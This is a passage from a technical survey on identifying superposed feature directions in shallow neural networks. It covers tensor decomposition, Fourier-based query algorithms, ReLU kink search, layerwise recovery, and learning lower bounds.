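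Both sets of experiments used only random directions. The results are good evidence that false maxima are rare for random directions, but they don't show what happens when features form clusters of similar directions, as they may in a language model.

The method must fail by the time m reaches d(d + 1)/2, because W is then the space of all symmetric matrices and every direction has a score of 1. Problems begin slightly earlier, at about d(d − 1)/2 features, because W then starts to contain rank-one matrices that don't belong to any feature. For 50 inputs, the lower limit is 1,225 features, and the largest experiment reached 82 percent of it.

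In three dimensions the formula gives a limit of 3, but the cube's four features still work as a special case. Recovery fails when (1, 0, 0) is added as a fifth feature. W then contains every symmetric matrix whose second and third diagonal entries are equal, so any direction (a, b, c) with b² = c² has a score of 1. These directions form two full circles on the sphere. All five features lie on the circles, but nothing in W distinguishes them from the other points there.

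Higher derivatives raise this ceiling, but estimating all the n-th derivatives at one input takes on the order of dⁿ queries.

### Decomposing a single three-way tensor

Other algorithms have polynomial-time guarantees for recovering more than d random features. They start from a single three-way tensor, the sum of v_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ v_i. When all the strengths are equal, this tensor can be obtained from the third derivatives of a scalar network.

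According to *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (2015), plain power iteration takes polynomial time when the number of features m is at most a fixed multiple of the dimension d, but the time grows exponentially with that multiple. It can handle up to about d^(3/2) features if it starts close enough to a true direction, so the main difficulty is finding such a starting point.

*Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that reaches about d^(3/2) random features. It relies on higher-order tensors being easier to decompose, because their components are closer to orthogonal. The inner product of v_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ v_i and v_j ⊗ v_j ⊗ v_j is (v_i · v_j)³, so if two directions have an inner product of 1/64, their triple products have an inner product of only about 0.000004. The higher-order tensor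 isn't available, so the algorithm solves a large convex optimization problem to find a stand-in consistent with the original tensor, then applies simultaneous diagonalization to the stand-in.

This algorithm is far too slow to run. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) gives its running time as (md)^C, with C at least 12. For d = 4,096 and m = d^(3/2), that is at least 10^108 steps.

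Ding and colleagues reach the same number of features much faster by building the higher-order tensor directly. They first multiply the tensor by itself along one index and rearrange the result into a d² × d² matrix:

sum over all i and j of (v_i · v_j)(v_i ⊗ v_j)(v_i ⊗ v_j)ᵀ

The terms with i = j are the signal, and their sum has size about 1. The terms with i ≠ j are interference. For random directions they partly cancel, and their total size is about m/d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. The signal is therefore much larger than the interference only if m is well below d^(3/2). The algorithm applies the same step again to get a six-way tensor. It then extracts some of the directions from random combinations of the tensor's slices, refines them by power iteration, subtracts them and repeats.

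With the matrix multiplication bounds known in 2022, this takes about d^6.05 steps, or about 7 × 10²¹ at d = 4,096. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 80 days, ignoring the constant and logarithmic factors the bound omits. With m features, the error in each direction is about √m/d. At this d, the error is 1/8, or about 7 degrees, for 262,144 features (d^(3/2)), and just over 1 degree for 8,192 features.

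### Is d^(3/2) a real barrier?

When the number of random features m is between d^(3/2) and d², a three-way tensor still has a unique decomposition, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. Wein gives evidence that no fast way exists by studying algorithms that compute each coordinate of a direction as a polynomial in the tensor's entries. Many standard methods, including those based on eigenvectors, are roughly equivalent to polynomials of degree around log d. Wein draws all entries of the factors at random from 1 and −1, and makes one factor slightly stronger than the others to give the algorithm a definite target. When m is well below d^(3/2), a polynomial of degree around log d finds the target almost perfectly. When m is well above d^(3/2), even polynomials whose degree grows as a small power of d do no better than always guessing zero. By a common rule of thumb that relates degree to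 running time, this suggests that any algorithm would need time exponential in a power of d.

This result doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since another kind of algorithm might succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. In Wein's example, the target is 1.1 times as strong as the other factors. Each of the others adds a whole number to every entry of the tensor, so the part after the decimal point reveals the target. A little noise defeats this trick, so Wein regards the result as evidence of hardness only when there is some noise. For other problems of this kind, predictions from low-degree polynomials have closely matched the performance of the best known noise-tolerant algorithms.

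The barrier applies to an algorithm that receives one three-way tensor. Fornasier and colleagues mention it as evidence that networks with between d^(3/2) and d² features may be hard to identify, but their algorithm can sample Hessians at any number of inputs. Rearranging the four-way tensor with terms v_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ v_i into a d² × d² matrix gives columns that also span the space W. For four-way tensors, Wein's threshold is d². The success of Hessian sampling with 1,000 features in 50 dimensions, where d^(3/2) is only 354, therefore doesn't contradict the barrier.

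### Noise that isn't random

A shallow network can't express all of a language model's behaviour. The part it misses has structure, so we have no reason to expect this error to cancel like random noise. The safest guarantee is one that holds under adversarial noise, meaning any error up to a given size.

*A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Hopkins, Schramm and Shi, 2022) proves such a guarantee for four-way tensors with up to about d² factors. The directions only have to avoid certain degenerate arrangements, so they don't have to be random. A number κ measures how far they are from these arrangements.

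The algorithm starts from the same space W as the subspace power method. It combines the elements of W with arbitrary vectors to form three-way tensors, and keeps those that are symmetric in all three indices. Except in degenerate cases, these are exactly the span of the v_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ v_i. From this space and the original tensor, the algorithm constructs a three-way tensor whose factors are orthogonal, which is the easy case. There can be more than d of these factors because the new tensor is in d² dimensions.

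If the rearranged noise matrix has spectral norm at most ε/log d, and the size of the tensor satisfies some further bounds, the algorithm finds at least 99 percent of the directions. The inner product between each estimate and the nearest true direction is at least 1 − C(ε/κ²)^(1/8), where C is a constant.

That exponent greatly weakens the guarantee. If κ and the constant are both 1, an inner product of 0.9 requires ε to be about 10⁻⁸. Still, Hopkins and colleagues point out that most iterative methods, such as power iteration, tolerate only noise that shrinks as a power of d. Ma and colleagues' method also withstands adversarial noise, including on three-way tensors, but it is too slow to use.

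The robust algorithm takes about m² d³ steps. With m = 262,144 features in d = 4,096 dimensions, that is about 5 × 10²¹ steps, close to what Ding and colleagues' algorithm needs. The input is a bigger problem, since a four-way tensor in 4,096 dimensions has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up about a petabyte.

### Exact algorithms from algebra

Polynomial-time algorithms can do more if the data are exact. In *Computing linear sections of varieties*, Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022) study the second half of Fornasier and colleagues' problem, which is to find all the rank-one matrices in a given space. This is NP-hard in the worst case, but for almost every space of sufficiently small dimension, their algorithm solves it in polynomial time and certifies that it has found them all. For symmetric matrices, their general theorem gives a limit of d(d − 1)/6 features, or about 2.8 million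 at d = 4,096. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) cites a 2025 paper by Dastidar, Weicht and Wein that improved the threshold for finding rank-one matrices.

With exact Hessians, random directions are recoverable in polynomial time well into the range where the subspace power method has no such guarantee. The gap in Fornasier and colleagues' result exists because gradient ascent is difficult to analyse, and it doesn't show that the problem itself is hard.

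Researchers have also made progress on tensors with one output direction per feature, such as the Hessian tensor. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024) describes an algorithm by Koiran that decomposes almost all tensors with up to 4d/3 factors. It needs only four slices of the tensor, which for a Hessian tensor are the Hessians of four outputs. *Multi-subspace power method for decomposing partially symmetric tensors* (2025) extends the subspace power method to tensors in which only some of the indices are symmetric, such as Hessian tensors.

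*Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, November 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that works whenever Kruskal's condition holds. The algorithm also works under Lovitz and Petrov's more general condition, which can be checked in polynomial time, whereas checking Kruskal's is NP-hard. After running the algorithm, one can therefore often prove that the decomposition is the only one with so few factors. The directions don't have to be random or incoherent, and a Hessian tensor at a single input is enough if every feature has a nonzero strength there. But Kruskal's condition can't hold for more than 3d/2 − 1 features, so this result doesn't affect the d^(3/2) barrier.

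Sivan assumes exact real arithmetic, as do Johnston and colleagues, and neither gives a bound on the error their algorithms can tolerate. The tolerance may be very small, because Johnston and colleagues' algorithm generalizes FOOBI, an older method for four-way tensors, and the error tolerance that Hopkins and colleagues list for FOOBI shrinks exponentially with d. Finite differences could not come close to the accuracy FOOBI would require in 4,096 dimensions.

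## When features are close together: searching with queries

Liu assumes a minimum angle between feature directions instead of incoherence, and doesn't use matrix or tensor decompositions. The algorithm evaluates the function at chosen inputs, finds the frequencies the function contains, and uses them to recover the feature directions.

### What Liu proves

As before, L is the largest slope of any response, γ is the smallest sine of the angle between two directions, and ε is the largest error in the answer to a query. The user chooses a target accuracy ε′, a radius R and a failure probability δ. If ε is below 1/N, for some N polynomial in d, m, L, R, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a sum of features that is within ε′ of f at every input of length up to R. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in N. The guarantee needs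 some limit on input length because finitely many queries can't determine a function everywhere.

A corollary gives the same accuracy ε′ for the directions, up to sign. The algorithm returns no false directions and misses only features whose response stays within ε′ of a straight line between −R and R. Unlike Fornasier and colleagues' algorithm, it works without being given the response functions, which can differ from feature to feature.

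### Why nonlinear responses determine the directions

When responses are linear, their individual directions cannot be recovered, because the responses add up to a single linear function. A classical argument about ridge functions, which are the subject of *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020), explains why linear responses are the only responses with this problem.

If two different sums of features agree at every input and use k different directions between them, subtracting one from the other gives a sum g of k terms that is zero everywhere. For a vector c perpendicular to one of the directions, replacing g(x) with g(x + c) − g(x) cancels the term for that direction and turns every other response into the difference between two shifted copies of itself. After k − 1 such steps, only one term is left, and it must also be zero. A continuous response can satisfy this only if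 it is a polynomial of degree at most k − 2.

A polynomial whose slope is bounded everywhere must be a straight line. So if a direction appears in only one of the two sums, its response must be linear, and every direction with a nonlinear response appears in both. The earlier example with two squares had a second, wrong pair of directions. Counting both pairs gives k = 4, which allows polynomials of degree 2.

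This argument works for any number of features in two or more dimensions. In the pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the closest two directions are 36 degrees apart, ignoring sign, so γ is 0.59. The ReLU readout is nonlinear, so the sum of its five outputs would be enough to identify all five directions. The argument also doesn't depend on how the features line up with neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two orthogonal features by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both, even though the features remain orthogonal. Liu's conditions involve only the angles between features, which rotation doesn't change.

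Liu presents identifiability as a new reason for optimism, in contrast to the older view that superposition makes features impossible to identify. As an example of that view, Liu quotes a 2022 interpretability paper's claim that superposition leaves "no basis" in which activations are interpretable. That claim is compatible with Liu's result, because a basis contains only d vectors, while Liu's algorithm can return more than d feature directions. The classical argument already implies that nonlinear features are identifiable from exact values of f. Liu's main advance is a polynomial-time algorithm that finds them when those values contain small errors.

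### From features to lines

The Fourier transform writes a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector, which points in the direction in which the wave oscillates and is longer for faster waves. Take the usual directions v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), with responses sin(2t) and sin(5t):

f(a, b) = sin(2a) + sin(3a + 4b)

The first feature has frequency vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the second has (3, 4) and (−3, −4). These four points lie on two lines through the origin with directions v_1 and v_2.

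The frequency vectors of any feature σ_i(v_i · x) are all multiples of v_i, because the feature's value doesn't change when x moves at right angles to v_i. A sine has only two frequency vectors, while those of most other responses spread over the whole line through the origin along v_i. The frequency vectors of a sum of m features therefore lie on m such lines, and finding the feature directions means finding these lines.

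Some responses, such as the ReLU, grow without limit, so the usual formula for their Fourier transform doesn't work. Liu therefore multiplies f(x) by exp(−‖x‖²/(2ℓ²)), which fades to zero far from the origin. The multiplication blurs each line into a tube of width about 1/ℓ. At a distance of 3/ℓ from the line, the transform of a feature is about 1 percent as large as on the line.

All the tubes overlap near the origin. Two lines whose angle has sine γ are tγ apart at a distance t from the origin, so their tubes separate once t is a few times 1/(γℓ). Features that are closer together therefore need a larger ℓ.

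Because of the overlap, the search misses features with linear responses. After the reweighting, almost all of a linear response lies within about 1/ℓ of the origin, where the lines cannot be told apart. The same is true of polynomials such as t³, so the algorithm needs bounded slopes. Liu proves that any other response with a bounded slope has a detectable part at least about 1/√ℓ from the origin, which is well outside the overlap when ℓ is large.

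### Measuring a slab of frequencies

Checking every frequency vector would take far too long in high dimensions. Liu instead measures the mass in a slab, which is the total squared size of the transform over all frequency vectors with one coordinate close to a chosen value c. This takes four steps:

1. Draw a random point x from a wide Gaussian and a random number s from another Gaussian.
2. Query f at two points that are s apart along the chosen axis, with x halfway between them.
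3. Multiply the two answers together, and multiply the result by the complex wave exp(−ics).
4. Average over many draws, with a small correction for the reweighting.

If f contains waves with frequency c along that axis, the product of the two answers also oscillates with frequency c as s changes. Multiplying by exp(−ics) cancels this oscillation, so the average stays away from zero, while other frequencies average out.

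In the example, with the first axis and a large ℓ, the average product for a given s is ½ cos(2s) + ½ cos(3s). Suppose a slab centered at c gives a frequency y the weight exp(−10(y − c)²). The measured mass is then 0.25 at c = 2 and at c = 3, about 0.04 halfway between them, and about 0.00001 at c = 1. The slabs at −2 and −3 also have mass 0.25 each, so the four masses sum to 1.

### The search

The search can skip every slab without mass. Within the slab at 3, it measures the second coordinate and finds mass only at 4. This gives the point (3, 4), which is (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length one. The slab at 2 gives (2, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). The two negative slabs give the same directions with the opposite sign.

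Liu's inspiration was a 1989 algorithm by Goldreich and Levin for Boolean functions, whose inputs are strings of bits. A function of n bits has 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients, too many to check one by one. Their algorithm measures the total weight of large groups of coefficients and subdivides only the groups with substantial weight.

In d dimensions, Liu's search works as follows:

1. Smooth f slightly and estimate its derivative along a fixed direction from differences between nearby values. Use this derivative in place of f.
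2. Choose a random set of d perpendicular axes.
3. Lay a fine grid over the first two coordinates of the frequency vector, leaving out the area around the origin. Start a separate search from each grid point.
4. Add one coordinate at a time. For each possible value of the next coordinate, measure the mass near the coordinates fixed so far, and discard values with too little. If several neighbouring values pass, keep one.
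5. After fixing all d coordinates, rescale the vector to length one. Remove near-duplicates from the final list.

Step 1 keeps the responses bounded, since the slope of σ_i is at most L. It also turns a linear response into a constant, which gives no information about its direction.

Step 2 uses random axes so that all m lines will probably remain distinct in the first two coordinates. If they do, each starting point is close to at most one line, and that line determines the other coordinates. With the standard axes, different lines could look the same. For example, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) would both appear as (0.6, 0).

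As a result, each search follows a single path. If each coordinate had only ten possible values, a complete grid in 4,096 dimensions would have 10^4096 points. Liu's search would start from 100 points and, for each one, measure ten values for each of the other 4,094 coordinates, about 4 million slabs in total.

Step 4 must keep only one value. A line can pass between two grid values, so that both have enough mass. If the search kept both every time, the number of candidates could double at each coordinate. After choosing a value, the algorithm widens the slab in that coordinate so that it doesn't lose mass that lies slightly to one side of that value.

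### Fitting the responses

Once the algorithm has a direction u close to v_i, it estimates the Fourier transform at many points along the line through u. Away from the origin, almost all of the transform on this line comes from feature i, so inverting the transform there gives that feature's response up to a constant.

The algorithm does this for the derivative of f along each of the d coordinates and then integrates to approximate f. It gets the combined effect of the linear features from the slope of f at the origin, without separating them. This stage uses a smaller ℓ than the search, which widens the tubes and makes small errors in u less harmful.

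### What the generality costs

Liu doesn't specify the polynomial in the running time, but the constants in the proof imply a very large one. They require ℓ to grow at least as fast as m^75. The grid in step 3 has ℓ^6/d points, up to a constant factor, so the number of starting points grows at least as fast as m^450. With two features, m^450 is already more than 10^135. Liu only set out to show that some polynomial suffices, and better constants would probably reduce the exponent a lot. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone could run this algorithm on a network of realistic size, and Liu reports no experiments, so there is no evidence that it works faster in practice.

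The condition on errors is also demanding, because the function must be within ε of a sum of features at every input, with ε smaller than 1/N. A model that resembles a shallow network only on average, or only on activations that occur in ordinary text, doesn't satisfy this condition. The algorithm typically queries inputs of length around ℓ√(d/2), far outside the range of activations that a language model normally produces.

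The theorem also assumes a scalar output. For a vector-valued network, one could apply the algorithm to the inner product of the output with a fixed vector, but this would miss any feature whose output direction is perpendicular to that vector.

### Earlier algorithms that look for kinks

When every response is a ReLU, queries can reveal the directions much more directly. Along a straight line through the input space, the output of a shallow ReLU network consists of straight pieces, which meet at kinks where a unit switches on or off. Take

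f(a, b) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(0.6a + 0.8b)

and move along the line b = 1 from left to right. The gradient is (0, 0) until a = −1.33, then (0.6, 0.8) until a = 0, and (1.6, 0.8) after that. The first jump is (0.6, 0.8) and the second is (1, 0), so each jump in the gradient is one of the feature directions. This works however many features there are and however small the angles between them, as long as the kinks are far enough apart to distinguish.

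Binary search can find the kinks. If the gradient in the middle of an interval differs from the gradient at the left end, the left half contains a kink. Otherwise, the search moves to the right half. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, use this method to reconstruct shallow ReLU networks with any number of units, whereas earlier work with a similar guarantee required linearly independent directions. Their method requires the network to avoid certain coincidences, such as two kinks in almost the same place. A tiny random change to the weights is enough to ensure this. The number of queries is proportional to md, plus m times a logarithmic term that depends on how close the network is to such a coincidence. With 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, md is about 34 million.

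A kink doesn't determine the sign of a direction, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have a kink in the same place. Some earlier algorithms tried every combination of signs, which takes up to 2^m attempts. Daniely and Granot avoid this search with the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which shows that a wrong sign changes the function only by a linear term. They can therefore choose any signs and add one linear function at the end.

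They also extend the method to networks with two hidden layers, if the first has at most d units and the output always depends on each of those units. The main new step is a test that determines which layer a kink comes from.

Binary search fails if some features nearly cancel. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example

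ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ)

This function is zero except for a small bump between a and a + δ. The gradient is usually zero at both ends and in the middle of the search interval, so binary search cannot determine which half contains the bump. Any method needs about 1/δ queries to find the bump.

Chen and colleagues therefore approximate f without trying to recover every unit. They divide a random line into many equal intervals, use the changes in gradient between intervals as candidate units, and fit a combination of the candidates by linear regression. The algorithm takes polynomial time without any assumption about angles. Its result is close to f on average over Gaussian inputs, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee recovery. In Liu's formulation, the three units in the example count as one feature because they share a direction, and their combined response is the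 bump. Liu's algorithm can miss this feature if the bump is smaller than the error tolerance.

None of these methods works for a smooth response such as tanh, because the gradient of a smooth network changes everywhere and the difference between the gradients at two points is a mixture of all the features. The algorithms also rely on the exact shape of the ReLU. For example, Daniely and Granot detect a kink by checking whether two differences between outputs are exactly equal. Liu's method is much slower, but it works for smooth responses and tolerates some error.

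### Recovering the layers of a deep network

In a deep network, the first layer's directions affect the output only through several later layers. Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020), in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, recover only the subspace that these directions span. For ReLU networks with m linearly independent first-layer directions, their algorithm finds at least m/2 dimensions of this subspace from about md log m queries. In their experiments, it often found the whole subspace, including in a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 80, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units.

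Tang and colleagues recover every weight at every layer, but for a much narrower class of networks. Each unit raises its input to the same even power k ≥ 4. There are no biases, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, and no layer is wider than the one before it. These conditions make f convex, so the set of inputs with f(x) ≤ 1 is also convex. The algorithm samples uniformly from this set with a random walk called hit-and-run, which repeatedly picks a random direction and moves to a random point in the set along that direction.

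To see how this reveals the first layer, suppose there are as many features as inputs, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the v_i. For a random input x from the set, let z = Vᵀx be the vector of inner products v_i · x. Because the power is even, changing the sign of any entry of z leaves f unchanged. Positive and negative values of z_i z_j are therefore equally likely when i and j differ, and they cancel in the average. This makes the average of z zᵀ a diagonal matrix, Λ. The same argument applies to the derivatives of f with respect to the entries of z, and gives a second diagonal matrix, D. In terms of quantities that the algorithm can measure:

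average of x xᵀ = (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Λ V⁻¹

average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ = V D Vᵀ

Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives V D Λ V⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of V. They don't have to be orthogonal because the product isn't symmetric in general. If there are fewer features than inputs, the algorithm first uses gradients to find the subspace the features span and then works inside it.

These steps rely on the assumptions described earlier. Linear independence makes V invertible, and a bounded condition number keeps the inversion from greatly magnifying errors. The diagonal entries of DΛ are the spectral signatures, which must differ enough to tell the features apart. Tang and colleagues prove that some networks satisfy this spectral-gap condition. But the later hidden layers in their examples are very close to the identity matrix, so it remains unclear how often other networks satisfy it.

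After recovering one layer, the algorithm can find an input that produces any chosen values at that layer. The input sometimes has to contain complex numbers, but f is a polynomial, so the algorithm can calculate f's value there from a few real queries. The algorithm can then treat the remaining layers as a new network and repeat the process.

At the last hidden layer the entries of DΛ are all equal, so the algorithm compares two Hessians instead. Take f(a, b) = a⁴ + (0.6a + 0.8b)⁴. Its Hessians at (1, 0) and (1, 1) are

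H_1 = 12 v_1 v_1ᵀ + 4.32 v_2 v_2ᵀ

H_2 = 12 v_1 v_1ᵀ + 23.52 v_2 v_2ᵀ

The product H_1 H_2⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.61) and (0, 0.18). Its eigenvectors are the true directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), unlike the eigenvectors of a single Hessian.

The number of queries is polynomial for a fixed depth, but the polynomial is large. Recovering the first layer to accuracy ε takes about md + m^13/ε² queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^15. Errors grow from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs a more accurate first layer. With D layers, the total grows roughly as m^(D²), with a further term proportional to D in the exponent. Treating f as an arbitrary polynomial would take far more queries, about d^256 with fourth powers and five layers.

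Tang and colleagues tested the main steps on a network with eight inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. They recovered the weights accurately for powers of 4, 6 and 8.

They also show that training a second network to imitate the first can fail, even if the second has the right shape. In their example, the true function is ½x_1⁴ + ½x_3⁴, but the imitating network has directions along x_2 and x_3. Most of the training inputs have x_1 and x_2 equal in size, so both networks give the same output on them. Any small change to the imitating network would spoil this agreement, so the wrong directions are a local minimum, even though the error on a few other inputs is not zero.

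In a second example, the imitating network has directions along x_1 and x_2, and the only training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Rotating the second direction towards x_3, until its x_3 coordinate is t, changes the loss from 1/16 to

1/16 − t⁴/8 + t⁸/16

At t = 0.1, the loss has fallen by only 0.02 percent, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that this direction is correct. Tang and colleagues chose the inputs in both examples to cause these problems, so the examples don't show how often training fails on ordinary data.

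## When only data are available: training a student or a sparse autoencoder

Someone with only stored inputs and outputs can't choose where to evaluate the network. They can still train a second network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs, and then read feature directions off the student's weights. Theorems guarantee that this works for some special kinds of network. They can't cover all shallow networks because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some are too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from samples.

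### What the lower bounds rule out

Most lower bounds for learning from samples concern statistical queries. In a statistical query, the algorithm specifies a function of the input x and the output y, and receives the average of that function over the data distribution, to within a tolerance τ. It can't evaluate the network at an input of its choice. An average over n samples typically has an error of around 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to roughly 1/τ² samples. In a correlational query, the function is y times a function of x alone. Gradient descent on the squared error uses the outputs only through averages of this kind.

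To see why correlational queries can fail, take

f(a, b) = |a + b| − |a − b|

This network has two features at right angles. Flipping the sign of b flips the sign of f, so on Gaussian inputs f has zero correlation with every function that ignores b, and likewise for a. If a and b are two unknown coordinates out of 4,096, a correlational query gives no information about which coordinates they are unless it involves both, and there are about 8.4 million possible pairs.

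*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes lower bounds that use parity-like sign patterns. For example, a network can have one ReLU unit for each of the 1,024 ways to assign signs to ten coordinates, with output weight 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. There are about 3.6 × 10^29 ways to choose ten coordinates out of 4,096, and the functions for different choices are all uncorrelated. If we scale a query and these functions to norm one, Bessel's inequality implies that the squared correlations between the query and all the functions add up to at most 1. At a tolerance of 0.001, which corresponds to a million samples, one query can detect at most a million of the functions, so finding the right one could take more than 10^23 queries.

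If we could evaluate the network at chosen inputs, we could easily find the ten coordinates by starting from a random input and changing one coordinate at a time. This would take 4,097 evaluations, and the output would change only when we changed one of the ten. Distinct feature directions in this network are at least 37 degrees apart, so the difficulty doesn't come from features being close together.

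A bound on correlational queries doesn't apply to algorithms that use y in other ways. In the two-coordinate example, y² is four times the smaller of a² and b², so it tends to be larger when a² or b² is large. Averaging y²(x_i² − 1) for each coordinate x_i would identify a and b with only 4,096 queries.

Other bounds cover more algorithms. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) proves that some shallow networks with fewer units than inputs require exponentially many statistical queries of any kind, even after small changes to their weights. But the tolerance in the theorem is around 1/d, which corresponds to d² samples, or 17 million for d = 4,096, so an algorithm that averages over more data could escape the bound. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time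 algorithm can learn every shallow ReLU network from Gaussian inputs. Liu notes that statistical-query lower bounds apply even to a network with one feature if the response can be arbitrary.

These worst-case results leave open whether some algorithm can learn most of the networks that training produces. They are about prediction, but recovering the directions can't be much easier when the response functions are known, because someone who had the directions could find the strengths by linear regression and then predict the output. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) concludes that such bounds explain why theorems about learning these networks need assumptions on the weights.

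### The squared error as a sum of tensor problems

For Gaussian inputs, training a student turns out to be a form of tensor decomposition. Ge, Lee and Ma (2018) showed this in *Learning One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*. Suppose all features share a response function σ, and feature i has strength s_i. We can write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials:

σ(t) = c_0 h_0(t) + c_1 h_1(t) + c_2 h_2(t) + …

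The first three normalized Hermite polynomials are h_0 = 1, h_1 = t and h_2 = (t² − 1)/√2. For unit vectors v and w, the average of h_j(v · x) h_k(w · x) over Gaussian inputs is zero if j and k differ, and (v · w)^k if they are equal. For k = 2, this follows because the average of (v · x)²(w · x)² is 1 + 2(v · w)².

The number (v · w)^k is also the inner product of two k-way tensors, v ⊗ … ⊗ v and w ⊗ … ⊗ w. Call these v^⊗k and w^⊗k. If the student has directions w_j and output weights a_j, multiplying out the squared error and collecting terms gives

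average error = sum over k of c_k² ‖(s_1 v_1^⊗k + … + s_m v_m^⊗k) − (a_1 w_1^⊗k + a_2 w_2^⊗k + …)‖²

So the student is trained to decompose one tensor for each k, using the same directions for all of them. When the responses are squares, only c_0 and c_2 are nonzero. The error then depends on the directions only through a matrix, which is why the earlier example with two squares has a second, wrong pair of directions with zero error. For a ReLU, all even coefficients from c_4 onward are also nonzero, and these terms can resolve the ambiguity.

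Gradient descent may still fail to find the right directions. Ge and colleagues trained ReLU students with the same number of units as the original network. Training failed even when the true directions were orthogonal and every step used fresh samples, apparently because the error has local minima at wrong directions. Students with extra units seem to have less trouble.

They then kept only the terms for k = 2 and k = 4. Gradient descent on this simpler error found the true directions of randomly generated networks, but they couldn't prove that it always would. So they designed another objective from the fourth-order terms, which penalizes two estimates for overlapping with the same feature and rewards each estimate for aligning with a single feature. They proved that all its local minima are at the true directions, up to order, sign and a small error. The theorem requires linearly independent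 directions and positive output weights.

### Students that find one feature at a time

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ordinary squared error can be enough if the student starts with very small weights. It assumes orthonormal feature directions, standard Gaussian inputs and a shared response function that is even and known to the student. The response's information exponent, the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is nonzero, must also be greater than 2. This exponent is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for a square and 4 for the Hermite polynomial h_4. Requiring more than 2 removes the matrix term, which can't separate the features.

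Each student unit has a weight vector w and contributes ‖w‖² σ(w · x / ‖w‖) to the output. The direction of w estimates a feature direction, and its length determines the estimated strength. Each training step uses one new sample to update all the weight vectors together.

The case σ = h_4 shows how this works. Let q be the squared inner product between a unit's direction and a feature of strength s. While all the units are short, they barely affect one another, and q grows at a rate of about 8sq². Solving this equation gives

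q(t) = 1 / (1/q(0) − 8st)

For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, q(0) is typically about 1/4,096. With s = 1, the formula goes to infinity at t = 512. After 90 percent of that time, the unit is still 87 degrees from the feature, and after 99 percent it is still 81 degrees away. Then it converges almost at once. (The formula is accurate only while q is small, but the rest of the convergence is fast.)

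This sudden convergence keeps units from converging to the same feature. If a second unit starts with a q 10 percent smaller, it is still 87 degrees from the feature when the first unit converges. The first unit then grows longer until it reproduces the feature's contribution to the output. That removes the feature from the remaining error, so the second unit is no longer pulled towards it and can converge to something else. Ren and colleagues call this automatic deflation, by analogy with the tensor method. The first feature found is the one with the largest product of s and q(0) for any unit, much as in the tensor power method.

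They prove that, with high probability, a student with slightly more than m log m units finds all m features, as long as m is at most a small power of d. With an information exponent of k, the number of samples is about

d^(k−1) / s_min²

times a polynomial in m, where s_min is the smallest strength. For k = 4, two effects combine to give d³. A unit needs time of order d/s to converge, and because single samples are so noisy, the step size can be only about s/d². At d = 4,096, d³ is about 7 × 10^10, before the other factors.

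Weak features take longer to find, but they don't require an enormous student. If the i-th strongest feature has strength proportional to i^(−0.8), the 100th takes about 40 times as long to find as the first. The squared error falls abruptly each time the student finds a feature, but with many features these drops merge into a smooth curve. Ren and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions. The simulation used the exact average error, so it didn't test how many samples the student needs, and it had far more features than the theorem allows in that many dimensions.

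Something similar may happen in deeper networks. Kumar and Haupt (2025) observed in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that when training starts from small weights, new groups of neurons become active in stages. They proved only parts of this behaviour, near certain saddle points, and they don't claim that the neurons match the features of another network.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

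An earlier theorem in *Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) allows some overlap between features, provided that c_max is small compared with 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. This is similar to the condition for the subspace power method, which allows about 64 random directions at d = 4,096. The student isn't given the responses, which are polynomials that can differ between features but must share an information exponent p greater than 2.

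Training has two stages. In the first, each student unit is trained independently to increase the correlation between its output and y. With enough randomly initialized units, some will converge to each feature. The second stage fixes the directions and fits the output weights by regression, with a penalty that can help discard units that didn't converge. The theorem itself guarantees accurate prediction, but its proof also shows that each feature has some units aligned with it.

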